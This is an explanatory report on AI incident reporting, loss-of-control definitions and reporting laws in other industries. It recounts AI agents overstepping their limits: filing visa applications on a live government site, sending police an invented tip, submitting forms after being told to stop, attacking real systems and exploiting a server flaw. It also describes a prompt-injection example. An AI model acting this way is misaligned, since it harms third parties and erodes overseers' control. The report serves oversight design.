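# Incident reporting and loss-of-control case studies as inputs to AI oversight design

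## What incident reporting, investigation and loss of control mean

Incident reporting means telling a regulator, or another body that can act on the information, that a system has caused harm or broken a safety limit. Aviation and other hazardous industries have long relied on it. In the 2020s, governments began to apply it to artificial intelligence, including AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. An agent can be attacked like any other software, but it can also enter systems its operator never directed it to.

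In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the US State Department that a model under test had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website. A department spokesman said that all 20 were incomplete, so the department had processed none of them, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. One case in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), summarised in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, involves an unreleased research model that had a practice copy of a government form to fill in. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, treats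 this case and the visa filings as one event. That is plausible, but Anthropic has not publicly named the agency that received the form.

A regulator would first need to know when the AI agent filed the visa applications, and press accounts disagree. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of the filings to August 2025 and one to May 2026, while HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates all of them to May and August 2026. The White House said that Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September 2026. By PJ Media's dates, 19 filings therefore went unnoticed for about thirteen months, and by HuffPost Greece's, for one or two. A regulator would also want to see the model's instructions and learn whether anything marked the live site as off limits, how Anthropic found the filings, whether other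 models had done the same, and what the company changed afterwards.

Somebody then has to decide how much the incident matters. Anthropic described the cases in its report as having "minimal real-world impact". The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that oversees AI development and safety, called what Anthropic had disclosed to it "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

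### Hazard, near miss, incident, accident

A hazard is a condition, while the other three are events. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), which applies safety engineering methods to AI companies, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the system's environment. A model being tested with a live browser and instructions to complete a government form is in such a state even if it never submits anything.

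A near miss is an event that caused no serious harm but could foreseeably have done so. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or broke a safety limit, and an accident is an incident that caused serious harm nobody intended. If the model had filled in the live visa form but stopped before submitting it, that would have been a near miss. The model broke a limit by submitting the form, so the event was an incident. It would have become an accident if, for example, the false applications had kept a real applicant from getting an urgently needed visa.

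Published definitions differ on where a near miss becomes an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into two groups. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition many policy documents borrow, requires actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of certain rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The visa filings probably wouldn't qualify under the OECD's definition, since the department processed nothing, but they might well qualify under the database's. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 leave the general term "incident" undefined. Each sets its reporting threshold (the legal test an event must meet before a company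 has to report it) by defining a narrower category, a "serious incident" in the EU and a "critical safety incident" in California.

Nobody has settled whether repeats of the same failure count as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list among their unsolved questions. For example, one company's test models sent 20 forms in two separate months, which could count as one incident, two or 20. Any claim that incidents have doubled depends on which counting rule is used.

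### From detection to revised rule

The term "incident reporting" often covers four activities: detecting that something has happened, reporting it to someone outside who would not otherwise know, investigating why it happened, and revising the rules for developers in response. Different people with different incentives carry out these activities, and success at one does not ensure success at the next.

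Another case from Anthropic's October disclosure shows the difference between the first two. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The department's spam filter caught it. PJ Media reports that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting", but detection took 72 days and reporting only nine. A strict deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened only the nine days. The 72 days depended on how closely Anthropic reviewed its own transcripts, which it had begun doing only that July.

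The rest of the cycle cannot happen unless an incident is detected, and automated monitors miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. They also find that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses, which mature high-risk industries collect routinely.

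If a company detects an incident but does not report it, other developers can learn about the failure only by experiencing it themselves. Outsiders whose systems an agent has touched also cannot check those systems for damage.

Without investigation, incident reports show a regulator outcomes but not causes. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked the systems of real organisations during security tests. The company's inquiry, quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, found that the model had been "told it was operating in a simulation without internet access", although a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. A regulator who knew only about the attacks might have written rules about the model's behaviour and overlooked the test environment. Such an inquiry needs records, and Sidhu and colleagues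 want them to cover the organisation's approvals and documented safeguards as well as the agent's actions and permissions.

If nobody revises the rules, an investigation produces only a document that people may not read. Revising the rules also affects monitoring, where the cycle starts, because companies tend to look for what the rules define as an incident.

In practice, a demand for remedies can come before an outside investigation. On 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its report, the Super Intelligence Force declared that notifying affected parties and repairing the harm was "not optional". Anthropic had contacted the State Department a day earlier, which left too little time for any outside inquiry into the causes. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, citing the news site Axios, reports that the Force specified neither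 penalties nor a means of enforcement.

### Loss of control as a matter of degree

Loss of control can be partial, although the phrase suggests a single moment after which nobody can stop the machine. A supervisor may still be able to halt an agent without knowing what it has already changed. Another may see everything the agent does, but with a half-hour delay, which is too late to prevent damage that takes five minutes.

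Carlucci and colleagues build their definition around that time limit. They study AI agents that write code and run infrastructure inside the companies that develop them. They say control is lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment soon enough to prevent serious harm to the organisation or to society. Correctly ordering the AI to stop after the damage is done does not count as control. Control can also be lost without a dramatic event. If an AI system can alter the codebase and has a part in training and monitoring, many small changes may gradually weaken control, even though each looked acceptable when someone approved it.

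They compare this account with two others. In their summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the science chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves "loss of control" for a permanent and irrecoverable loss of human oversight. Stix and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, treat it as a spectrum. The three accounts lead to different conclusions about the visa filings and about an invented case in which an agent disables part of its developer's monitoring and staff need a week to restore it.

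| Account | What it requires | Visa filings | Monitoring disabled for a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Some position on a spectrum | Perhaps, at the low end | Yes, further along |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Permanent, irrecoverable loss of oversight | No | No |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Inability to intervene in time to prevent serious harm | Probably not, since no serious harm was in prospect | Yes, if serious harm could have followed within the week |

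The strictest definition of loss of control is of little use for a reporting regime (the rules on who reports which events, to whom and how fast). Carlucci and colleagues count no catastrophic losses of control so far, so a regime with that threshold would receive no reports until a catastrophe had already happened. Defining loss of control as a spectrum would include smaller cases, though a regulator would still have to choose the point at which a report is required. An auditor could apply the organisational definition by comparing the time people need to intervene with the time the agent needs to do harm. However, Carlucci and colleagues limited that definition to the developer's own systems, so it would not cover the visa forms, which ended up in someone else's.

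This suggests a working definition of loss of control for oversight, as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm, and which comes in degrees.

### Control incidents and control near-misses

A company needs an event that it can date and describe, because a condition is hard to report. On 16 October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defined such an event in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The guidance uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" (SI) for such systems.

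An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set, either to define the task or to keep humans in charge of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 crossed an explicit limit. It was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. The false tip in Philadelphia broke at most an implicit limit, because the instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The definition does not require a wish to disobey, and both cases could occur without one.

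The definition does not require harm either, and an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies therefore classify events by how close they came to breaking a limit, whereas the OECD and most policy documents start from harm. If an agent breaks out of its test environment but does no damage, that is a full incident under the agencies' definition and at most a near miss under a harm-based one, so counts from the two kinds of regime will not match.

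The word "significant" is vague. The agencies mention the nature of the actions and the degree of impact as factors in severity, but leave severity scores to future work. The visa filings meet the other conditions if the model was told to use a practice form, and Hoefer thinks they look "a lot like" a control incident. Anthropic and the White House would probably disagree about whether 20 incomplete forms are significant. Nobody has to follow the guidance, but lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect its wording to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

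The agencies define a cybersecurity incident by its target, which is a computer system or its information, and a control incident by its source, which is an AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without instructions. A control incident can also happen without a break-in, for example when an agent makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery it should have left alone.

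In one example of prompt injection, hidden text on a web page tells a travel-booking agent to send its user's passport details to a stranger, and the agent obeys. Because an attacker directed the action, the agencies treat it as instructed and do not regard it as the primary cause of a control incident. It is a cybersecurity incident, with the user's data as the target. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company objects that this exclusion leaves a blind spot for the companies that suffer the damage. He has services to sell, but he is right that the victim's loss is the same whether or not an attacker directed the agent. The exclusion makes sense for finding causes, because filtering out hostile text and restraining an agent that strays without outside direction require different fixes. But an operator may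 not know on the day of discovery whether hidden text steered the agent, so a duty to report only control incidents would require part of the investigation before the report.

The misconfigured test is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the fault in the security tests mentioned above lay in an outside company's test environment. The evaluators had asked the models to attack simulated targets, but Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. These were cybersecurity incidents for the victims. It is less clear whether the actions were uninstructed, because the models had been told to attack and had false information about where they were. However, the agencies list the exploitation of a misconfiguration "introduced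 by human error" among their examples of control incidents, and the operator plainly meant the attacks to stay inside the test. The case is therefore probably a control incident, but two honest companies could classify it differently. There is less doubt about a test that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August 2026. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.

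Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents overlap more than the contrast between source and target suggests. The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, which ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool. According to Search Engine Journal, it found a script on the university's server, read the code, and used a flaw in it to run its own commands and finish its calculations. Nobody had told it to do so, and no attacker was involved. The event belongs in both categories because the agent was the source and the server was the target. The visa filings may belong in both too. The State Department said that nobody had breached its systems, but the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the agencies quote, also covers violations of acceptable-use policies, and submitting false forms to a government website may be one.

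### What each kind of evidence can answer

Definitions determine what goes into a report. Six kinds of evidence bear on how far reports can guide AI oversight. The history of other industries can show whether serious accidents lead to reporting laws, and what else had to happen first. Comparative studies of reporting systems can show whether people report when the rules require it, and whether safety improves when they do. An investigation of a single AI incident, such as the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, can establish what happened and which conditions made it possible. Incident databases and other collections can show which failures recur, at least among the cases that somebody noticed and made public. Causal analysis can identify the points at which a different control would have interrupted the sequence of events. Tests of current law against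 known cases can show which of them a company would have had to report.

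## How accidents in other industries led to reporting laws

Reporting laws often follow a disaster, and investigators often find that somebody had already seen a smaller version of it. Five histories from aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and computer security only partly support the idea that a duty to report would have prevented the disaster, because in several of them the regulator already had the warning.

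### TWA Flight 514 and the Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 strong crosswinds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 from Indianapolis, diverted to Dulles. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the flight's approach in *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). The plane was 44 miles from the airport when the controller cleared it for the approach to runway 12 without mentioning an altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend directly from 7,000 feet to 1,800, the altitude his chart gave for a point much closer to the runway. He noticed that the same chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for one of the routes in, discussed it with his crew, and decided that the clearance allowed the lower figure. The plane hit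 Mount Weather, in cloud, at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people aboard.

The NTSB named the crew's decision to descend as the probable cause, but traced that decision to unclear air traffic control procedures, which had left pilots and controllers with different ideas of who was responsible for what. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control and licenses pilots, had known about the confusion for several years. The US Air Force had corresponded with it about who was responsible for keeping planes clear of the ground. TWA itself wrote to the FAA on 1 July 1970 and called the situation potentially disastrous. It asked for complete agreement among pilots, controllers and inspectors on what a pilot may do after a clearance that gives no altitude. The FAA replied that it was studying the problem. That December it sent controllers an internal notice about a related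 misunderstanding, then cancelled it six months later.

Another airline's crew had made the same mistake and survived. In January 1974 the airline had started a programme that let its pilots report incidents to the company anonymously and without punishment. In October one of its crews reported that they had descended to 1,800 feet about 25 nautical miles out on the same approach, and had realised only after landing that they had been too low. *ASRS*, a later NASA history, identifies the airline as United and dates the flight to six weeks before the crash.

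According to NASA, no method then existed for sharing news of the near miss with other airlines. The NTSB reported, however, that the airline did contact the FAA, at the Dulles tower. The airline's representative left believing that controllers would in future give the clearance only about 30 miles out and would usually watch the flight on radar. The airline also showed the chart to several of its pilots, and they all read it correctly. It decided that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA and sent a reminder to its own crews. Other airlines never heard about the near miss, but the FAA had heard about it and the underlying ambiguity. The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act in time as a contributing factor.

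Witnesses also said that the FAA had no formal system for reporting unsafe procedures around airports, and that pilots and controllers kept quiet about them because they feared punishment.

The FAA set up a reporting programme before the NTSB had finished its investigation. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), a circular dated 9 May, invited pilots, controllers and anyone else to send reports to the FAA itself. If anyone involved in a violation reported it within five days, the FAA would waive discipline for everyone involved, except in cases of accidents, crimes, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The FAA also promised anonymity, as far as the law allowed, to those who asked for it in writing.

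The FAA's reporting system asked pilots to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, and many did not trust it. William Reynard, who directed the system that replaced it, recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that these misgivings soon became obvious. NASA designed the replacement and has run it since 15 April 1976. NASA could not punish pilots, had no airline to protect, and wanted the reports for its own research into human error.

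The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects a reporter's identity mainly by not keeping it. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA staff first look for crimes and accidents, which they pass on to the authorities with the name attached. For any other report, an analyst may telephone the reporter to ask what happened and why. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. It keeps no copy of the strip and removes the names of people and companies from the report, so nobody can later look up the reporter's name in its files. According to the FAA's current circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), nobody has breached this confidentiality while NASA has run the system.

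Reynard distinguishes two kinds of immunity. Use immunity means the FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. The FAA made this a regulation in 1979. Transactional immunity protects the reporter from a penalty even when the FAA learns of the violation in some other way. For example, if a controller sees on radar that a pilot has strayed into closed airspace, the FAA can investigate from the radar record and formally find a violation. But it will impose no fine or suspension if the pilot acted inadvertently, committed no crime, had no accident, showed no lack of competence, had no violation in the previous five years, and sent NASA a report within ten days of the event or of learning about it.

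Transactional immunity has always been more contentious than use immunity. The FAA narrowed its original waiver in July 1979, after a period of controversy. Reynard thought the broader version would eventually have ended the programme, because it was hard to reconcile with effective enforcement. He thought a reporting system might work without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

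In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations official, describes misunderstanding an air traffic controller. Another radio call drowned out part of the controller's message, so he thought he had permission to enter a block of airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. He flew through a corner of it without incident. He reported the mistake because the report would go neither to the regulator nor to an employer. The misunderstanding was similar to the one that brought down Flight 514, and without his report there would probably be no record of it.

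Reynard counted more than 297,000 reports in the system's first nineteen years, and over 70 per cent of them involved human errors. The design evidently overcame much of the fear that witnesses had described to the NTSB. NASA also shares lessons beyond a single airline by sending alerts to the FAA and others in aviation and publishing a monthly safety bulletin.

ASRS does much less about a regulator that doesn't act on a warning. NASA's Linda Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS neither monitors nor demands corrective action, since any appearance of bias could make people less willing to report. The FAA could have delayed acting on TWA's 1970 letter just as easily if it had arrived through NASA. The best argument that ASRS would have helped is that similar reports from several airlines might have been harder to put off.

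### Three Mile Island and the reports nobody connected

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, a relief valve in a reactor's cooling system at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, opened and failed to close. A control room light seemed to show that it had closed, but the light indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped, yet the level rose in the pressurizer, the tank that operators used to judge how much water the reactor held. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, though little radioactivity escaped.

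Operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, had done nearly the same thing in September 1977. The valve stuck there too, the level rose, and the operators interfered with the emergency water. The fuel was not damaged, because the reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and the operators isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated. One of the manufacturer's engineers wrote in an internal memo that at full power the core might well have been uncovered and damaged. Neither organisation told operators at other plants what to do if the same thing happened to them.

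The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported in October 1979, found that the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had disregarded several earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions for an accident like this one. It concluded that the companies involved had failed to acquire enough information about safety problems, to analyse it, or to act on it, and that the NRC had a similar problem.

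People outside the airline learned of the United near miss only through a telephone call to a control tower. Davis-Besse, by contrast, happened in an industry that already filed event reports with its regulator. The NRC (1980) sent a member of the public a review of the reports that plants had filed between 1976 and 1978. The industry lacked someone to compare those reports, recognise that one plant's problem affected every similar plant, and tell the others. In 1979 the NRC created an office to analyse operating data from all plants.

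In February 1980, eleven months after the accident, the NRC began requiring plants to notify it immediately of significant events, under 10 CFR 50.72. It published a second rule, 10 CFR 50.73, in July 1983 as the *Licensee Event Report System* (1983). *Federal Register Notice Publication* (Heltemes, 1983), a memo by the head of the new analysis office, describes the second rule as modifying and codifying an existing system. *Event Reporting Guidelines*, by MacKinnon and Sandin, explains for plant staff that the first rule covers immediate notification and the second a written report within 30 days. An immediate call lets the regulator respond to an emergency whose causes nobody yet understands, while the written report is for comparison with other events. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors*, a later notice, quotes the 1983 rule's aim of "identifying accident precursors",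 an aim that came directly from Davis-Besse.

After seventeen years, the NRC decided it was collecting too many reports. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis* (2000) proposed to reduce or eliminate reports of events with little or no safety significance, tie reporting duties more closely to risk, and allow more time where the agency did not need to act quickly. The final rule doubled the deadline for written reports to 60 days. If a reporting threshold is too low, an office looking for precursors can miss them among trivial reports.

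After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry moved faster than its regulator. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects and grades its members' plants. It also screens reports of events and sends the important ones to every operator, which nobody had done after the earlier incident at Davis-Besse. The companies had a strong reason to join, since another accident at any plant could have ended the industry. INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential so that managers can be frank with its inspectors, but this means the public cannot check its work.

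The clearest later failure also happened at Davis-Besse. In March 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. An NRC staff task force concluded that the agency, the plant and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience at other reactors. The operator, FirstEnergy, later admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million. By then the precursor rule and the system for sharing lessons had been in place for two decades.

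### Chernobyl and the duty to tell the neighbours

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, radioactive material on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, and Swedish authorities worked out that the contamination had come from abroad. The Soviet government made its first public statement that evening.

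States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, and it came into force a month later. It applies when an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material that may cross a border and affect the safety of people in another state. The state where the accident happens must "forthwith" notify the states that could be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, exact place and nature of the accident, and supply further details as they become available.

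All of this addresses the two and a half days of silence after the explosion, but not the warnings that came before it. During tests in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same general design in Lithuania, engineers found that lowering the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of reducing it. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert panel that advises the agency, reported in 1992 that people had apparently assumed the conditions in which this mattered would never arise. They did arise at Chernobyl, and when the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods probably made things worse.

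The same panel had published a first account in September 1986, the month of the convention. It relied on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna and put most of the blame on the operators. The 1992 account gave much more weight to the reactor's design. Governments therefore agreed on the treaty while they had a poor understanding of the cause. This hardly mattered for a notification rule, since Sweden should have been told about the accident whatever its cause. But a treaty on reactor operation written that September might have focused too much on the operators.

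The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has no inspectors or penalties, and the state that has the accident decides whether it meets the threshold for notification. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur naturally. Olivier Masson and colleagues compared the measurements in a 2019 paper and concluded that it had most likely come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. Russia denied this, and no state has accepted responsibility. The levels were too low to harm anyone in the rest of Europe, so a government could argue that it had no duty to notify, and the convention provides no way to test that argument.

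### Ford, Firestone and General Motors

In the late 1990s, the treads of some Firestone tyres began to peel off at speed, often on the Ford Explorer, which could then roll over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in May 2000, and Firestone recalled about 6.5 million tyres that August. NHTSA eventually linked 271 deaths in the United States to such tyre failures.

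Several organisations had each held some of the evidence. Firestone had claims from injured customers. Ford had begun replacing tyres in Saudi Arabia in 1999, and American law did not require it to tell NHTSA about a campaign abroad. An analyst at State Farm, a large insurer, had noticed 21 failures of one Firestone tyre and told NHTSA about them in July 1998, but the agency did not open an investigation.

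Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act within about two months of the recall, and President Clinton signed it on 1 November 2000. Much of the Act addressed what had gone wrong. A manufacturer must now tell NHTSA within five working days about a safety recall or similar campaign in another country. It must also regularly send the agency "early warning" data, including claims of death and injury, customer complaints, warranty figures and reports from its field staff. NHTSA wrote the detailed rules in 2002, and manufacturers first submitted data in 2003. The Act did little about warnings like State Farm's, which the insurer had sent to NHTSA voluntarily.

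The next big defect arose under the new reporting system. In the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other General Motors (GM) cars, a weak ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. GM began its recall in February 2014 and extended it to about 2.6 million cars. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

NHTSA had held relevant information for seven years. In 2007 the head of one of its divisions proposed investigating airbags that had failed to inflate in these cars, and the agency decided against it. The agency also had a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal 2006 crash, and the report connected the position of the ignition switch with the airbags. The Department of Transportation's inspector general audited NHTSA in 2015 and found that staff had overlooked the report. The auditors also found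 that the agency did little to check whether manufacturers' early warning data were complete and accurate.

GM shares the blame with the regulator. It had approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number, which made it hard for anyone comparing older and newer cars to see why only some of them failed. Its engineers had long treated the stalling as a matter of customer convenience, according to an inquiry GM commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas. In 2015 the company agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case over what it had concealed. Still, the trooper had worked out the connection from one crash and a publicly available service bulletin. NHTSA had his report but did not recognise its significance, so more data would not obviously have helped.

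### SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and an unfinished rule

In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that intruders had got into its network through Orion, a widely used network management program. They had hidden malicious code in an update that Orion's maker, SolarWinds, sent to as many as 18,000 customers. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, which had used it to break further into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. No general federal law had required FireEye to report the breach to the government.

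Others had already seen traces of the SolarWinds attack. Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that the Justice Department had noticed strange traffic from an Orion server in May 2020 and had brought in outside experts, who contacted SolarWinds. The company's engineers could not find a flaw in their code. That autumn, the security company Palo Alto Networks blocked an attack on its own Orion server. Each organization handled what looked like a separate problem. A central body with both reports might have asked why both involved Orion, although the Justice Department's experts had asked a similar question and found no answer.

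On 7 May 2021 a criminal group encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45 per cent of the American East Coast's fuel. Colonial shut the pipeline for five days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. It contacted the FBI but not CISA, the cybersecurity agency that helps other companies defend themselves. CISA's acting director told a Senate committee that week that the FBI had brought his agency in. Later that month, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours.

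Congress then passed a law for all critical industries, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which President Biden signed on 15 March 2022, fifteen months after FireEye's announcement. A company in its scope must report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. The 72-hour deadline addresses FireEye's lack of any duty to tell anyone, and the 24-hour deadline addresses ransoms like the one Colonial paid. With an exception, the law also bars regulators from using what they learn solely from a report to take action against the company that sent it. This resembles pilots' use immunity, but CIRCIA reports go to a government agency that knows who is reporting.

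Almost none of this is in operation yet, because the duties depend on a rule that CISA has not finished. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) recounts that Congress required a proposed rule by March 2024 and a final rule within 18 months of the proposal. CISA published the proposal in April 2024. According to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026), CISA missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and then set a target of May 2026, citing the volume of comments. It missed that target and a later one of September. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and that the review was still pending on 11 November. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts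 that the rule will take effect in early 2027, more than six years after SolarWinds.

The scale of the rule explains much of the delay. CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026), and many of them already report to another federal agency. Companies asked for clearer definitions, lighter duties and less overlap. A US rule on reporting chemical accidents was delayed even longer. Congress told a new Chemical Safety Board to require these reports in 1990, but the board did not issue its rule until 2020, after a court ordered it to.

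Even after CIRCIA takes effect, an attack like SolarWinds may not be detected early. Under the proposal, a reportable incident must "actually" jeopardise a system or its information and have a substantial effect. The break-in at FireEye would probably qualify, but the attack that Palo Alto Networks blocked probably would not. The odd traffic at the Justice Department might not have qualified until somebody knew what it was.

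### Where the warnings stopped

| Case | Who had a warning | What happened to it | First new reporting rule or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 514 | TWA, United, the Air Force, the FAA | The FAA left the ambiguity in place; United alerted its own crews | FAA programme, after 5 months |
| Three Mile Island | Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC | Neither passed clear instructions to other plants | Immediate notification, after 11 months |
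| Chernobyl | Soviet designers and engineers | They assumed that the dangerous conditions would not arise | Convention, after 5 months |
| Ford–Firestone | Ford, Firestone, State Farm, NHTSA | NHTSA did not follow up; Ford had no duty to disclose its foreign campaign | TREAD Act, under 3 months after the recall |
| SolarWinds | The Justice Department, security companies | Nobody connected the separate traces | CIRCIA, after 15 months; rule still pending |
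| Colonial Pipeline | CISA, which had published it | It was available to any pipeline operator | Pipeline directive, after 3 weeks |

Colonial is an exception to the pattern in which word of an earlier incident failed to reach the people who could act on it. In February 2020, CISA published an alert about ransomware that had shut down a natural gas facility for two days. Fifteen months later, intruders entered Colonial's network through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. The company could have closed the account without any new information. The case supports requiring companies to report attacks quickly so that the government can help and warn others, but it gives little reason to think that reporting would have prevented this attack.

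In the other cases a warning existed, but only some of them support the usual remedy of requiring companies to tell the regulator. Ford's foreign campaign supports it, and United's near miss does with some qualification. The FAA, the NRC and NHTSA each had important information and did not use it. They needed staff who could recognise a pattern and someone with the authority to insist on an answer. The NRC's analysis office and INPO come closest to providing both. An AI regulator that received every report of a control incident would face the same problem and would start with less experience of recognising precursors.

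One recipient also cannot easily serve both learning and accountability. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine American industries and finds that few systems pursue both, because the two call for opposite designs. Pilots who expect a fine will not volunteer their mistakes, so ASRS separates the people who read reports from those who punish. The TREAD Act instead requires manufacturers to send evidence of their own defects to the agency that can force a recall, and GM acted as one would expect of a company in that position. The airline model also depends on regulators having another way to learn of incidents. Justin Philip Flores, in a reader comment on Accascina's article, pointed out that controllers can see planes without waiting for a pilot's report, whereas an AI regulator that relies on voluntary reports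 cannot observe incidents this way. Immunity is worth less to a company that expects nobody to find out, which matters for later arguments about safe harbours for AI developers.

### What these histories cannot prove

All five cases are famous because they ended badly and led to new rules. When a warning reaches the right person and no accident follows, there is usually no inquiry and no record. Shortly before Flight 514 crashed, a controller cleared another airliner for the same approach, also far from the airport and without giving an altitude. Its pilot asked how low he could safely go, accepted a different kind of approach, and landed. The NTSB learned of this only because it reviewed the day's traffic after the crash. Nobody knows how many other pilots had asked the same question in earlier years, so nobody can say how often the existing arrangements worked.

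Comparisons between industries have a similar weakness. Wei and Heim chose industries that already had robust reporting systems. This suited their aim of collecting design options, but it cannot show whether these industries are safer than those without such systems, or whether reporting is the reason.

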